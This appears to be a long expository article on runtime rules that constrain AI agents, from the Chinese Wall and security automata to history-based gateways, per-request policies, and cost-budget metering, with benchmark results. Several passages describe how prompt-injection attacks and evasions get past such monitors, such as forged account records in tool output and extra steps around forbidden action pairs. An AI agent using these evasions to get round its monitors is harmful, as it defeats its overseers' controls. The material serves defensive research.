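An agent can do serious harm without spending much. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's confidential files and to email people outside the company. Both permissions are reasonable, since some tasks require the files and others require writing to customers. But an agent that uses both in one run can leak a customer list for a few cents, well within a typical budget for money, tokens or calls.

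A fixed list of permissions can stop an agent from emailing confidential files to outsiders only by removing its access to the files or its ability to send external email. Either choice also rules out tasks that need the removed permission. The alternative is to let the agent keep both permissions until it reads a confidential file, then block external email for the rest of the run. More generally, such rules use an agent's past actions to limit what it may do next. A spending cap also works this way, but it tracks only the amounts spent.

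### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms limited what their staff could see based on their past work before anyone applied such a rule to software. An analyst who advises one oil company must not see the confidential plans of a competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this into a rule that a computer can check. The system groups the files about each company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. A user may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset she has already opened or to a conflict class in which she has opened nothing.

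Suppose the system holds data on a bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst may open any of it. If she opens A's files, she can still open the bank's, because the bank doesn't compete with A, but she can no longer open B's. If she had started with B, she would have lost access to A instead. To apply the rule, the system marks every file a user opens in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file.

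Military systems of the time compared a user's clearance with a label on the file. Brewer and Nash showed that this isn't enough to prevent conflicts of interest. If a manager wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's work on another company, her clearance doesn't show whether she has already read a competitor's files.

The basic rule can fail when people share data. Suppose one analyst can read A and the bank, and another can read B and the bank. If the first analyst copies A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash prevented this by forbidding users to write to one dataset while they can read confidential data from another. But Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that each user can then write to only one object, and only early on.

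The wall also requires more staff. A firm that advises five competing carmakers needs at least five analysts, because no analyst may see the files of more than one carmaker. With agents, the firm could start a fresh run instead of adding an analyst, provided that nothing carries over from earlier runs.

### A rule as a state machine

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a more general way to write such rules, called a security automaton. The automaton has a set of states, and for each state it lists the actions a program may take and the state each action leads to. A monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and checks every action before it happens. If the action isn't listed for the current state, the monitor halts the program.

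Schneider's first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule for the agent with confidential files works in the same way:

| State | Read a confidential file | Send external email | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allowed, moves to Exposed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exposed | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

If the agent sends an email, reads a confidential file and tries to send another email, the monitor allows the first two actions and refuses the third. The monitor has to remember only which of the two states the agent is in, no matter how long the run lasts.

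Schneider also worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's actions and halt the program. Such a rule must be a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can undo it. A $500 spending cap qualifies because a total of $501 breaks it whatever comes next. Basin (2012) notes that access rules based on history are also safety properties.

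Other goals fall outside it. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else between taking a payment and delivering the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver. It also can't enforce exactly the rule that a program reveals nothing about a secret, because that depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. The email rule is a stricter substitute, since it also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

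Most monitors for agents refuse a single action and let the agent try something else. Schneider found that a monitor with this option can't enforce a wider range of rules than one that can only halt the agent, though refusing single actions is clearly more convenient.

In practice, the weak point is deciding what counts as sending. An agent might send data through an email tool, a web form, a calendar invitation or a shell command. If the operator forgets to mark one of these as external, the machine will be in the right state but still allow the leak.

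### A rule as a sum

Two states are enough for the email rule, but a spending total needs a number that changes with every payment. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "an approval must come before this payment". In its plain form it can't add. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks logs against a version of the logic that can. One of their rules limits how much each customer withdraws over a rolling window. With a limit of $10,000 and a window of 31 days, including the current day, it reads roughly as follows:

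for every user u: the sum of all amounts a where withdraw(u, a) happened in the last 31 days ≤ 10,000.

A monitor that used this rule to block withdrawals would decide as follows:

| Day | Requested withdrawal | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 | Allow |
| 10 | $3,000 | $7,000 | Allow |
| 20 | $3,000 | $10,000 | Allow |
| 25 | $100 | $10,100 | Refuse |
| 32 | $4,000 | $10,000 | Allow, because day 1 has left the window |

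MonPoly's logic works with sets, which hold each item only once, so a simple version of this rule would count the two $3,000 withdrawals as one. A customer could withdraw $3,000 every day without the total rising. Basin and colleagues avoid this by including the time of each withdrawal in the rule, which makes the two entries different.

Mistakes like this are a reason to check the rules as well as the program that applies them. *LEANGUARD*, the policy engine with a journal of earlier events, comes with a proof that its program reaches the correct verdict for every possible history. The proof was checked by computer using Lean, a language for writing such proofs. But if a rule is badly written, the program will still apply it as written.

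*Tether* (2026) addresses this second problem. The user states a property that the policy should guarantee, and a language model tries to prove in Lean that the property holds for runs of any length. Lean checks the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a possible counterexample. The policy in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, so errors would be easy to miss when reading it.

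### The Agentic Principal Chain

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) combines rules about forbidden combinations with cumulative limits. Its design is called the Agentic Principal Chain, after the line of authority from a person to an agent and then to any sub-agents. A gateway keeps a record of each session and checks every tool call against it.

Each session has six ceilings, which limit how many times agents can pass the task on, the total potential harm (Muruaga's "blast radius"), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combining of separate domains, and the cost of computing. The agent can't negotiate any of them, and they can only fall as the task passes from one agent to the next.

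The gateway also checks that a call fits the task the user declared at the start. High-impact calls need a single-use approval tied to that exact action. If the gateway can't record a call in its log, it refuses the call.

### A budget for harm

The blast radius is an attempt to count harm in the way a spending cap counts dollars. Every resource gets a score from 0 to 1, which by default is

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

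Scope measures how many people or systems the resource affects. Muruaga gives these examples:

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| External email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

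Suppose a session has a ceiling of 1.5. After the agent sends one external email, 0.72 remains. The agent can still use a customer's record, which would use up the remainder, but it can't use the production database.

The company that deploys the system sets the scores, and its choice of weights can change which action counts as worse. With the default weights, an external email scores higher than a customer's record. If the company gave sensitivity a weight of 0.4 and the other two factors 0.3 each, the record would score 0.79 and the email 0.71. Muruaga suggests deriving the scores from a company's existing risk assessments, but none of the benchmark tests shows whether the scores match the damage agents do.

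Adding the scores together also treats very different harms as interchangeable. With a ceiling of 1.5, an agent could change ten calendar entries, which total 1.4, but the gateway would block the eleventh. If the company raised the ceiling to 2.8 to allow twenty entries, it would also allow three uses of the production database, which total 2.64. Separate limits, such as twenty calendar changes and no database changes, would avoid this. The ceiling on irreversible effects helps only with actions the company has classed as irreversible.

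### Two theorems and what they assume

Muruaga proves two results about the design. Blast Radius Monotonicity says that a sub-agent can never reach a resource that was out of reach for the agent above it. An agent can reach a resource r only if r is within its permissions and

score(r) ≤ ceiling − amount already used.

The proof assumes that each sub-agent gets no more permissions than its parent, that its running total starts at or above its parent's, and that the scores are the same for every agent in the chain. For example, after the external email above, the parent has used 0.78 of its 1.5. By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is at most 70% of its parent's, or 1.05, so a sub-agent that starts at 0.78 has at most 0.27 left. That is enough for a calendar entry but nothing else in the table. The theorem applies along a single chain, and dividing one budget among several sub-agents raises further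 problems.

The operator lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading and sending externally. Composition Soundness is the result that if every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair, no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The proof is that when the agent attempts the second action of a pair, the record already contains the first, so the gateway refuses.

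This holds only if the list is complete and fixed for the session and the gateway checks actions one at a time. Completeness matters most. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. Muruaga has not yet had a computer check the proofs.

Forbidden pairs are also less precise than the state machine above, because they block two actions in either order. The state machine lets an agent send an email and then read a confidential file. To keep ordinary work possible, the user's declared task can lift the ban on a pair, for example when someone asks the agent to read a report and email it to a client. The theorem then no longer rules out leaks that use that pair.

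An attacker can also avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying a file's contents into a new document and sending that to a colleague. The gateway can block this by forbidding the longer sequence of read, write, send internally. Unlike pairs, these sequences take order into account, and the user's declared task can't exempt them.

### Testing the gateway with inserted attacks

Muruaga's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. Attacks in AgentDojo normally succeed only if the model follows the instructions in a prompt injection. Muruaga instead inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results measure the gateway regardless of how well the model resists manipulation.

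| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Tampering, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen of the 609 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's call had the same action type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, because the list didn't include the pair of reading and deleting.

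The protection made the agent substantially less useful. In a separate test of 949 combinations of task and attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for users' tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every call that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved such calls. Banking tasks had the largest drop under the stricter setting, from 68.8% to 50.0%. This is unsurprising, since paying a bill usually involves both reading something and sending money.

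These results don't show that the gateway needed a record of past actions to stop the attacks. Muruaga also tested Progent, whose rules apply to individual calls, with manually written policies. It too stopped all the attacks, and it interfered with ordinary work about as much as the gateway did. Agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks with Progent, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% with Muruaga's gateway and simulated approvals.

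The tests also provide little evidence about budgets. The public benchmarks covered forbidden combinations and declared tasks. The clearest test of a running total is one of Muruaga's own attack scenarios, in which an agent attempted three transfers against a limit of two and the gateway blocked the third.

In another of these scenarios, the agent read data in one session and sent it in the next. The gateway allowed this because its record of actions covers only one session and attacks across sessions are outside the design's scope.

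### Sapien: a policy written for each request

Muruaga's lists apply to a whole domain, but the right restrictions often depend on the task. For example, sending money is appropriate when a user asks for a refund, but it is probably theft when the user asks for an inbox summary. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues at Google described in October 2026, writes a new policy for every request.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the policy. The model doesn't see emails or web pages, so text planted in them can't affect the policy. The policy is an extended regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in a sequence. It can require one call before another, offer a choice, allow repetition, or let two jobs proceed side by side.

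For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before it pays. The payment must go to Acme, and the amount must match an invoice on the list, so the permitted amount depends on what the agent has found during the run. A pattern can also limit how many times the agent takes an action. If the pattern contains a single step for forwarding an email, the agent can forward only one, however many it reads.

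Some requests don't contain enough information for a full policy. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list. The language model then writes the rest of the policy from the list's contents, so anyone who can edit the list can add to the agent's permissions.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. This is a harder test than inserting one prepared call. They compared Sapien with a simple list of allowed tools that was also written for each request. The table shows the share of attacks each method ruled out.

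| Benchmark | Attacks per model | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the attacks on it use tools that the user's task also needs, which is why a tool list does so badly there. Sapien's advantage comes partly from tracking history and partly from policies that restrict details such as the recipient of an email. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a report the user had asked for, so no rule about the order of calls can catch them.

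Sapien had little effect on how many ordinary tasks agents completed. They completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did with no policy. On the smaller Toolathlon set, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs across the four models, compared with 45 without a policy. The main drawback was that tasks took longer. The average task on the full Toolathlon set took 679 seconds instead of 548, and writing the policy accounted for most of the difference.

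Sapien could probably enforce a total within one task, because its conditions are written in Python and it keeps a list of earlier calls when a step repeats. A condition on refunds could add up that list and refuse any refund that would take the total above $500, though Tiffany and colleagues don't show such a rule. The policy covers only one request, and its author has only the user's request and the tool descriptions to work from. Another component would therefore have to store the total and supply the limit to enforce a company's daily refund limit.

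### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applies rules about the order of actions even earlier, while the model is still writing a tool call. For example, a shop's customer service agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. Agent-C checks the call with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again. With commercial models, which don't give outsiders enough control over each token, it checks larger pieces of text.

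With Agent-C, the share of simulated customer service runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Agent-C blocks every call that breaks the rules used for scoring, so a perfect score is expected. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A task counted as complete only if the agent had followed the rules, so some of this gain follows from the definition.

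### How much history the benchmarks contain

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) suggests that popular benchmarks are poorly suited to testing rules that depend on past actions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly. They wrote five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

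In practice, none of the five rules needed any history. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and no later chance to ask for approval, and none of its 6,899 recorded runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and no added defence contained an approval. STAC, a set of attacks built from calls that look harmless individually, had approvals in only 6 of 483 runs. The rules therefore flagged almost every risky type of action, and a list of suspicious tool names would have given the same results. On those AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

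Two other rules did use history. One flagged a payment only if the recipient hadn't appeared in earlier account data, and the other flagged an email only if the recipient wasn't in the user's contacts. The table compares these two rules with the general rules for the same actions.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
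| Payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The history-based rules caused far fewer false alarms but missed somewhat more attacks. The comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs, but false alarms also fell in a larger sample covering many models.

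One rule in the study, which resembles a cumulative limit, allows at most two actions on a device within six hours. None of the benchmarks records the time of each action, so Kekatos and colleagues could test this rule only on logs they had written themselves, where MonPoly gave the expected verdicts. The test confirms that the logic can express a rate limit, but it doesn't show how often such a limit would catch a real problem.

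Better test data is possible. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a simulated user talks with the agent throughout the task, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't include labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would stop.

### When an attacker writes the history

A rule that relies on past events is only as reliable as its record of them. The payment rule accepted any recipient who had appeared earlier in text formatted as an account record. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in that format naming the attacker as a recipient, and 94% of the 403 attacks that the rule had flagged then passed. The same trick worked for 99% of the 203 attacks flagged by the email rule.

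They then changed the rules to trust a name only if it came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted lines stopped working, and the rules flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it could still get past the rules.

A false record of a refund could loosen a spending limit in the same way, so the meter should take its figures from the payment service, never from text the agent has read.

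## Can an agent tell what it has spent and what it will need?

Suppose an agent with a $5 budget is halfway through a job. To stay within the budget, it needs to know that it has spent $3 and estimate whether the other half will cost $1 or $4. A meter can supply the first figure exactly, but the second is uncertain even for an agent with a perfect memory. The term "budget awareness" covers both remembering past spending and forecasting future spending, but an agent could be good at one and bad at the other. Researchers have tested forecasting much more thoroughly than memory.

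### Forecasting from a replayed run

Lin and colleagues tested forecasting by replaying finished runs. The agent first carried out a task without a budget while the researchers logged what each turn used. For every turn except the last, they then showed the same model the log up to that turn and asked how much more the run would need. The model had to answer with a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or declare that the task couldn't succeed within the budget. Asking during the live run would have mixed the tokens used for forecasting with those used for the task.

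On successful runs, a range earns a score only if it contains R, the amount the run went on to use, and a narrow range earns more than a wide one:

score = 1 − (upper end − lower end) / R, with a minimum of 0.

If the run used another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because it is too wide, and a range of 1,050 to 1,100 scores 0 because it excludes 1,000.

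Every prompt also included a summary of what the run had used so far, so the model didn't have to keep track of its past use and the results measure only forecasting.

The test covered four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens |
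| SWE-bench | Fix real software problems | 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Run a manufacturer's stock and finances for 24 weeks | Money, time and storage space |

Warehouse has no built-in point at which a run succeeds or fails, so the researchers paired each run with a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the pairs were achievable.

### Low forecasts and late warnings

The table shows how often the models' ranges contained the true remaining cost on runs that succeeded.

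| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts that were too low outnumbered forecasts that were too high. Within an environment, weaker models tended to make more optimistic forecasts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because an agent that underestimates a job will start work it can't finish within its budget.

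Success at a task only weakly predicted accuracy in forecasting its cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, but they say in one place that it concerns the accuracy of the ranges and in another that it concerns predictions of success or failure. They also say it covers all 20 combinations, but Warehouse has no success rate. Across the 15 remaining combinations in their results, the correlation between task success and accurate ranges is about 0.44, which is still modest.

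On Warehouse, the researchers also compared the models' predictions with simple extrapolation. If a run has used $400 in four of its twelve turns, extrapolation predicts that it will use another $800. The models usually predicted storage space better than this method did, especially early in a run, but extrapolation was often just as good for money.

The models were also late to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

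Even so, if the harness had stopped each run when the model first declared the task impossible, it would have saved 28% of the tokens on failed runs with Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The savings came mainly from Warehouse and SWE-bench, and were close to zero on Search-R1, where runs are short. These figures don't subtract the tokens used to ask for a forecast at every turn.

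Training improved predictions of success more than predictions of resource use. On Sokoban, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy in predicting whether a run would succeed. Its predicted ranges for resource use contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. The 47% applies only to Sokoban, though Lin and colleagues present it as a ceiling. The same model reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% for costs in Warehouse. Wide ranges also make a high percentage easy to reach. One version trained to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide was right more than 90% of the time, but the midpoints of its ranges were off by 170%. When the researchers moved trained models to a different task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

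### Why the cost of a run is hard to predict

An agent's spending is hard to predict partly because token use varies between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On average, the most expensive run on a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the largest difference was 30-fold. Human experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted cost.

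Each model also inspected the code and forecast its token use before starting. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Claude Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the job, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the forecast as on the job.

An ordinary program can do better once a run is under way. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, asked agents for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. They compared these with ranges from a small statistical model trained on logs of earlier runs:

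| When the forecast was made | Agent's own ranges | Model trained on logs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 52.7% correct | 82.0% correct |
| During the run | 77.0% correct | 91.2% correct |

The trained model did better partly because its ranges were wider. Those it gave before a run were about twice as wide as the agents'. The researchers had also used a separate set of tasks to adjust the model's ranges but not the agents', so widening the agents' ranges would probably close some of the gap.

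When forecasting a single number, the trained model was only slightly more accurate than the agent before the run. With GPT-5.4 on software problems, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecasts. During the run, the trained model's error fell to 80,000 and the agent's to 126,000. But the trained model depends on having suitable logs. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its mid-run errors were 47% larger than the agents' own, and they became 15% smaller only after it had learned from 20 examples.

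Models seem to be no better at forecasting how long a task will take them. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models judged which of two tasks would take them longer. They did no better than chance on pairs where the harder-looking task wasn't necessarily the slower one. The text a model receives includes no timing information unless the harness adds it.

### What agents remember of their own spending

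Almost no research directly tests whether agents can recall what they have spent. A good test would hide the running total, stop the agent partway through a job and ask how much it has spent. The nearest equivalent is *AgentTime* (2026), which asks agents how long a finished run took. The answer can be worked out from the transcript, but *AgentTime* notes that agents have trouble with time even with timestamps.

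Tokens are a special case because the transcript may not show how many the agent has used. Providers can charge for reasoning that doesn't stay in the conversation, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, so a model that counted every word it could see would still undercount. Purchases, refunds and deletions normally do appear in the transcript, and an agent could in principle add them up. Several experiments test whether agents can do something similar.

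Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track changing quantities, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, over 100 turns. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. The models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns but only about 10% after turn 20. When a program gave them the correct current state instead of the conversation history, they answered 65% to 71% correctly in those later turns.

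The models' answers gave little sign that anything was wrong. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike in wording, so asking an agent for its total twice and comparing the answers is a poor check.

These were small or old models (the others were Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B), and Şenol set the difficulty so that the questions would be hard for them even in isolation. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because the questions were too easy for it. So the collapse within 20 turns shouldn't be read as a forecast for current agents.

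But newer models have also failed at long ledgers. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long series of messages about who had paid for whom in a group, mixed with unrelated chat. The agents kept notes in files and then had to work out who owed what. On the 15 longest ledger tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 7%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 16%.

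The agents usually went wrong by skipping payments, recording the same payment twice or inventing payments, and rarely by getting the arithmetic wrong. One agent entered an €18 round of drinks a second time as "beers at the pub", and another recorded a €15 sandwich that no message mentioned. Advice on how to organise the notes helped some models, but errors remained.

Rare mistakes are enough to cause such scores. If an agent records each payment correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a ledger of N payments has no errors is

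p^N.

At 99% accuracy per payment, a ledger of 250 payments is fully correct only 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it is fully correct 78% of the time. The test counts any error as a failure, but a total that is wrong by €15 might be good enough for planning. A hard limit needs an exact total, because a skipped payment lets the agent overspend by the amount of that payment.

It helps an agent to write down a running total instead of counting back through its history. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models lost count of long rows of identical items, and extra reasoning typically did not help. The same models could carry a running value much further when it had a name. Reasoning does help when a model has to find the items in a longer text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), it raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, though accuracy still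 fell when the count was large and the text was long.

A total is even safer in a program variable, which the agent can change only by running code. In *CaveAgent* (2026), agents used variables to manage a simulated financial account and smart-home devices over 40 turns. One model made no errors, and the others scored between 81% and 99%, so some agents made wrong updates even though code handled the arithmetic.

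### What survives a summary

How much survives when the harness compacts a history into a summary depends heavily on the model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested whether three rules against cheating on a programming task survived. The instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for the user's constraints, but models often left them out:

| Model | Rules lost per summary, out of three |
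|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |

Results were better in 44 real sessions, where about 81% of users' constraints survived. Instructions about how to work or what to avoid were about six times as likely to disappear as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a description of the product from the files it has already written, but it can't recover a spending limit that way. These figures are for rules, and nobody seems to have measured how often a running total survives.

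Restarts are another gap in the evidence. An agent that restarts with an empty context has only its notes and whatever the harness passes on. The closest evidence comes from the ledger tasks, where agents had to answer from their notes. Those results suggest that a total rebuilt from an agent's own notes will often be wrong.

### Keeping to a stated budget

A model told to reason within a token budget, with no counter, has to keep count and plan ahead at the same time. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model given a budget of 10 tokens for a problem wrote 157, nearly twice as many as it wrote with a budget of 50. Below some point, a tighter budget makes the answer longer, an effect the paper calls "token elasticity."

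Later models don't necessarily show this reversal, but they still overrun tight budgets. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives these figures for Qwen3-8B:

| Stated budget | Average tokens used | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 69% over |
| 512 | 667 | 30% over |
| 1,024 | 735 | 28% under |

When the budget was four times as large, the model used only 70% more. The length of its reasoning seems to depend mostly on the problem and only slightly on the stated budget. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, behaved similarly.

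Training can make a model better at keeping to a budget, but only if the reward depends on the budget. When Lamb and colleagues rewarded a model just for completing tasks, it stayed poor at keeping to budgets. Budget-based rewards led to gains that carried over to ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks that the models hadn't trained on.

The choice of reward mattered a great deal. At each budget, Lamb and colleagues compared the share of tasks that agents completed within budget under each reward with the share under the best reward. Rewarding only success within budget fell short of the best by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Cutting runs off at the budget during training fell short by 7.6 points, and a penalty that grew steadily with the overspend fell short by 14. Combining a penalty for any overspending with one for its size had the smallest average gap, at 2.9 points.

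The training worked less well for some resources. Models generally used more steps or tokens when given larger budgets for them, but their use of app requests depended mainly on how hard the task was. Each trained model also handled only one kind of budget, whereas a real agent may have to track several at once.

None of this tests memory, because the models saw their remaining budget at every turn. Sun and colleagues removed the running count during training, but a model with a budget of five searches has little to remember.

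### Evidence from newer models

Few of these tests include the strongest models of late 2026, and none requires those models to forecast their own costs. But two benchmarks show how models newer than those in the replay study behave under a budget.

In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), five models did accounting tasks with budgets of $1 to $50, and the harness showed them roughly how many tokens remained at each step. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with $1 and 55.2% with $50. With $1, it scored zero on 39% of tasks, so it often ran out of money before producing even a partial answer. At budgets above $1, the models usually left some money unspent. Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per run, while Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5.25 and scored within four points of it. A model that leaves money unspent may have judged its needs well or stopped too early, and the scores can't be used to tell which.

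*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) found clearer failures. On questions that agents could answer cheaply, Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. GPT-5.4 kept its costs low, but largely by guessing, and only 25% of its answers were right even under lenient marking. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 did best on a separate set of tasks involving files and software, succeeding 65.1% of the time. An agent can stay within budget by giving up on the work, so its compliance rate means little unless its success rate is also known.

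### Which jobs to leave to the agent

Agents can reasonably decide how to use their remaining budget if a program tells them how much is left. They can also be asked whether a job still looks feasible, but models tend to warn late and are sometimes wrong when they do. A warning is therefore a good reason to pause for review, but the lack of one doesn't justify letting a run continue.

A company that runs the same kind of job every day can train a predictor on its logs to forecast what the next one will need. For an unfamiliar job, the agent's own estimate may be the best forecast available, but it needs a generous margin because most errors are underestimates.

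An agent can keep its own count when the numbers are small and mistakes do little harm, as with a suggested limit of five searches. Refunds, deletions and spending need an external tally, because an agent that leaves even one of five $100 refunds out of its count could exceed a $500 limit. Better models will make fewer counting errors, but there is little to gain from relying on them to keep the tally.

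## Can a limit stop spending before it is exceeded?

The cost of a model call is known only when the call ends, so many tools add it to a running total afterwards and block the next call once the total has reached the limit. The call that crosses the limit still goes through, however much it costs.

### Reservation and settlement

Providers let the caller set a maximum length for the answer, which puts a ceiling on the cost:

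most a call can cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price.

A meter can use this ceiling to set money aside before the call starts, which is called reservation. Replacing the reservation with the actual cost afterwards is called settlement. The procedure has four steps:

1. The meter works out the most the call could cost.
2. It adds this to what the agent has already spent and to the reservations for calls still running. If the sum is above the limit, it refuses the call.
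3. Otherwise it records the new reservation, and the harness sends the call.
4. When the call ends, the meter records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

Suppose an agent has a cap of $1.00 and has spent $0.92. Its next call has 10,000 input tokens at $3 per million and may produce up to 4,000 output tokens at $15 per million. The input costs $0.03 and the longest possible answer costs $0.06, so the reservation is $0.09. The meter rejects the call because the reservation would bring the total to $1.01. If the answer had been only 1,000 tokens, the call would have cost $0.045 and stayed under the cap.

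The harness could also lower the maximum output length instead of blocking the call. After paying for the input, the agent has $0.05 left, which buys 3,333 output tokens. The call can go ahead with that maximum, but a longer answer would be cut off.

To see why the method works, write S for the amount spent, R for all current reservations, r for the new one and B for the limit. The meter allows a call only if

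S + R + r ≤ B.

At settlement, the system subtracts r from the reservations, R, and adds the actual cost to the amount spent, S. As long as the actual cost is no more than r, S + R does not increase, so S never exceeds B. The check and the reservation must be one indivisible step, or two agents could reserve the same money.

### Khan's comparison

Khan tested this method against five common ways of limiting agents. The test used a case from the catalogue in which an agent built with LangGraph keeps retrying after an error. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 with a two-cent cap. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limited the number of steps. The LiteLLM gateway and a cost monitor that Khan wrote and attached to LangGraph counted dollars after each call. All five went over the cap in 30 out of 30 runs, while Khan's own library, which reserves in advance, never did.

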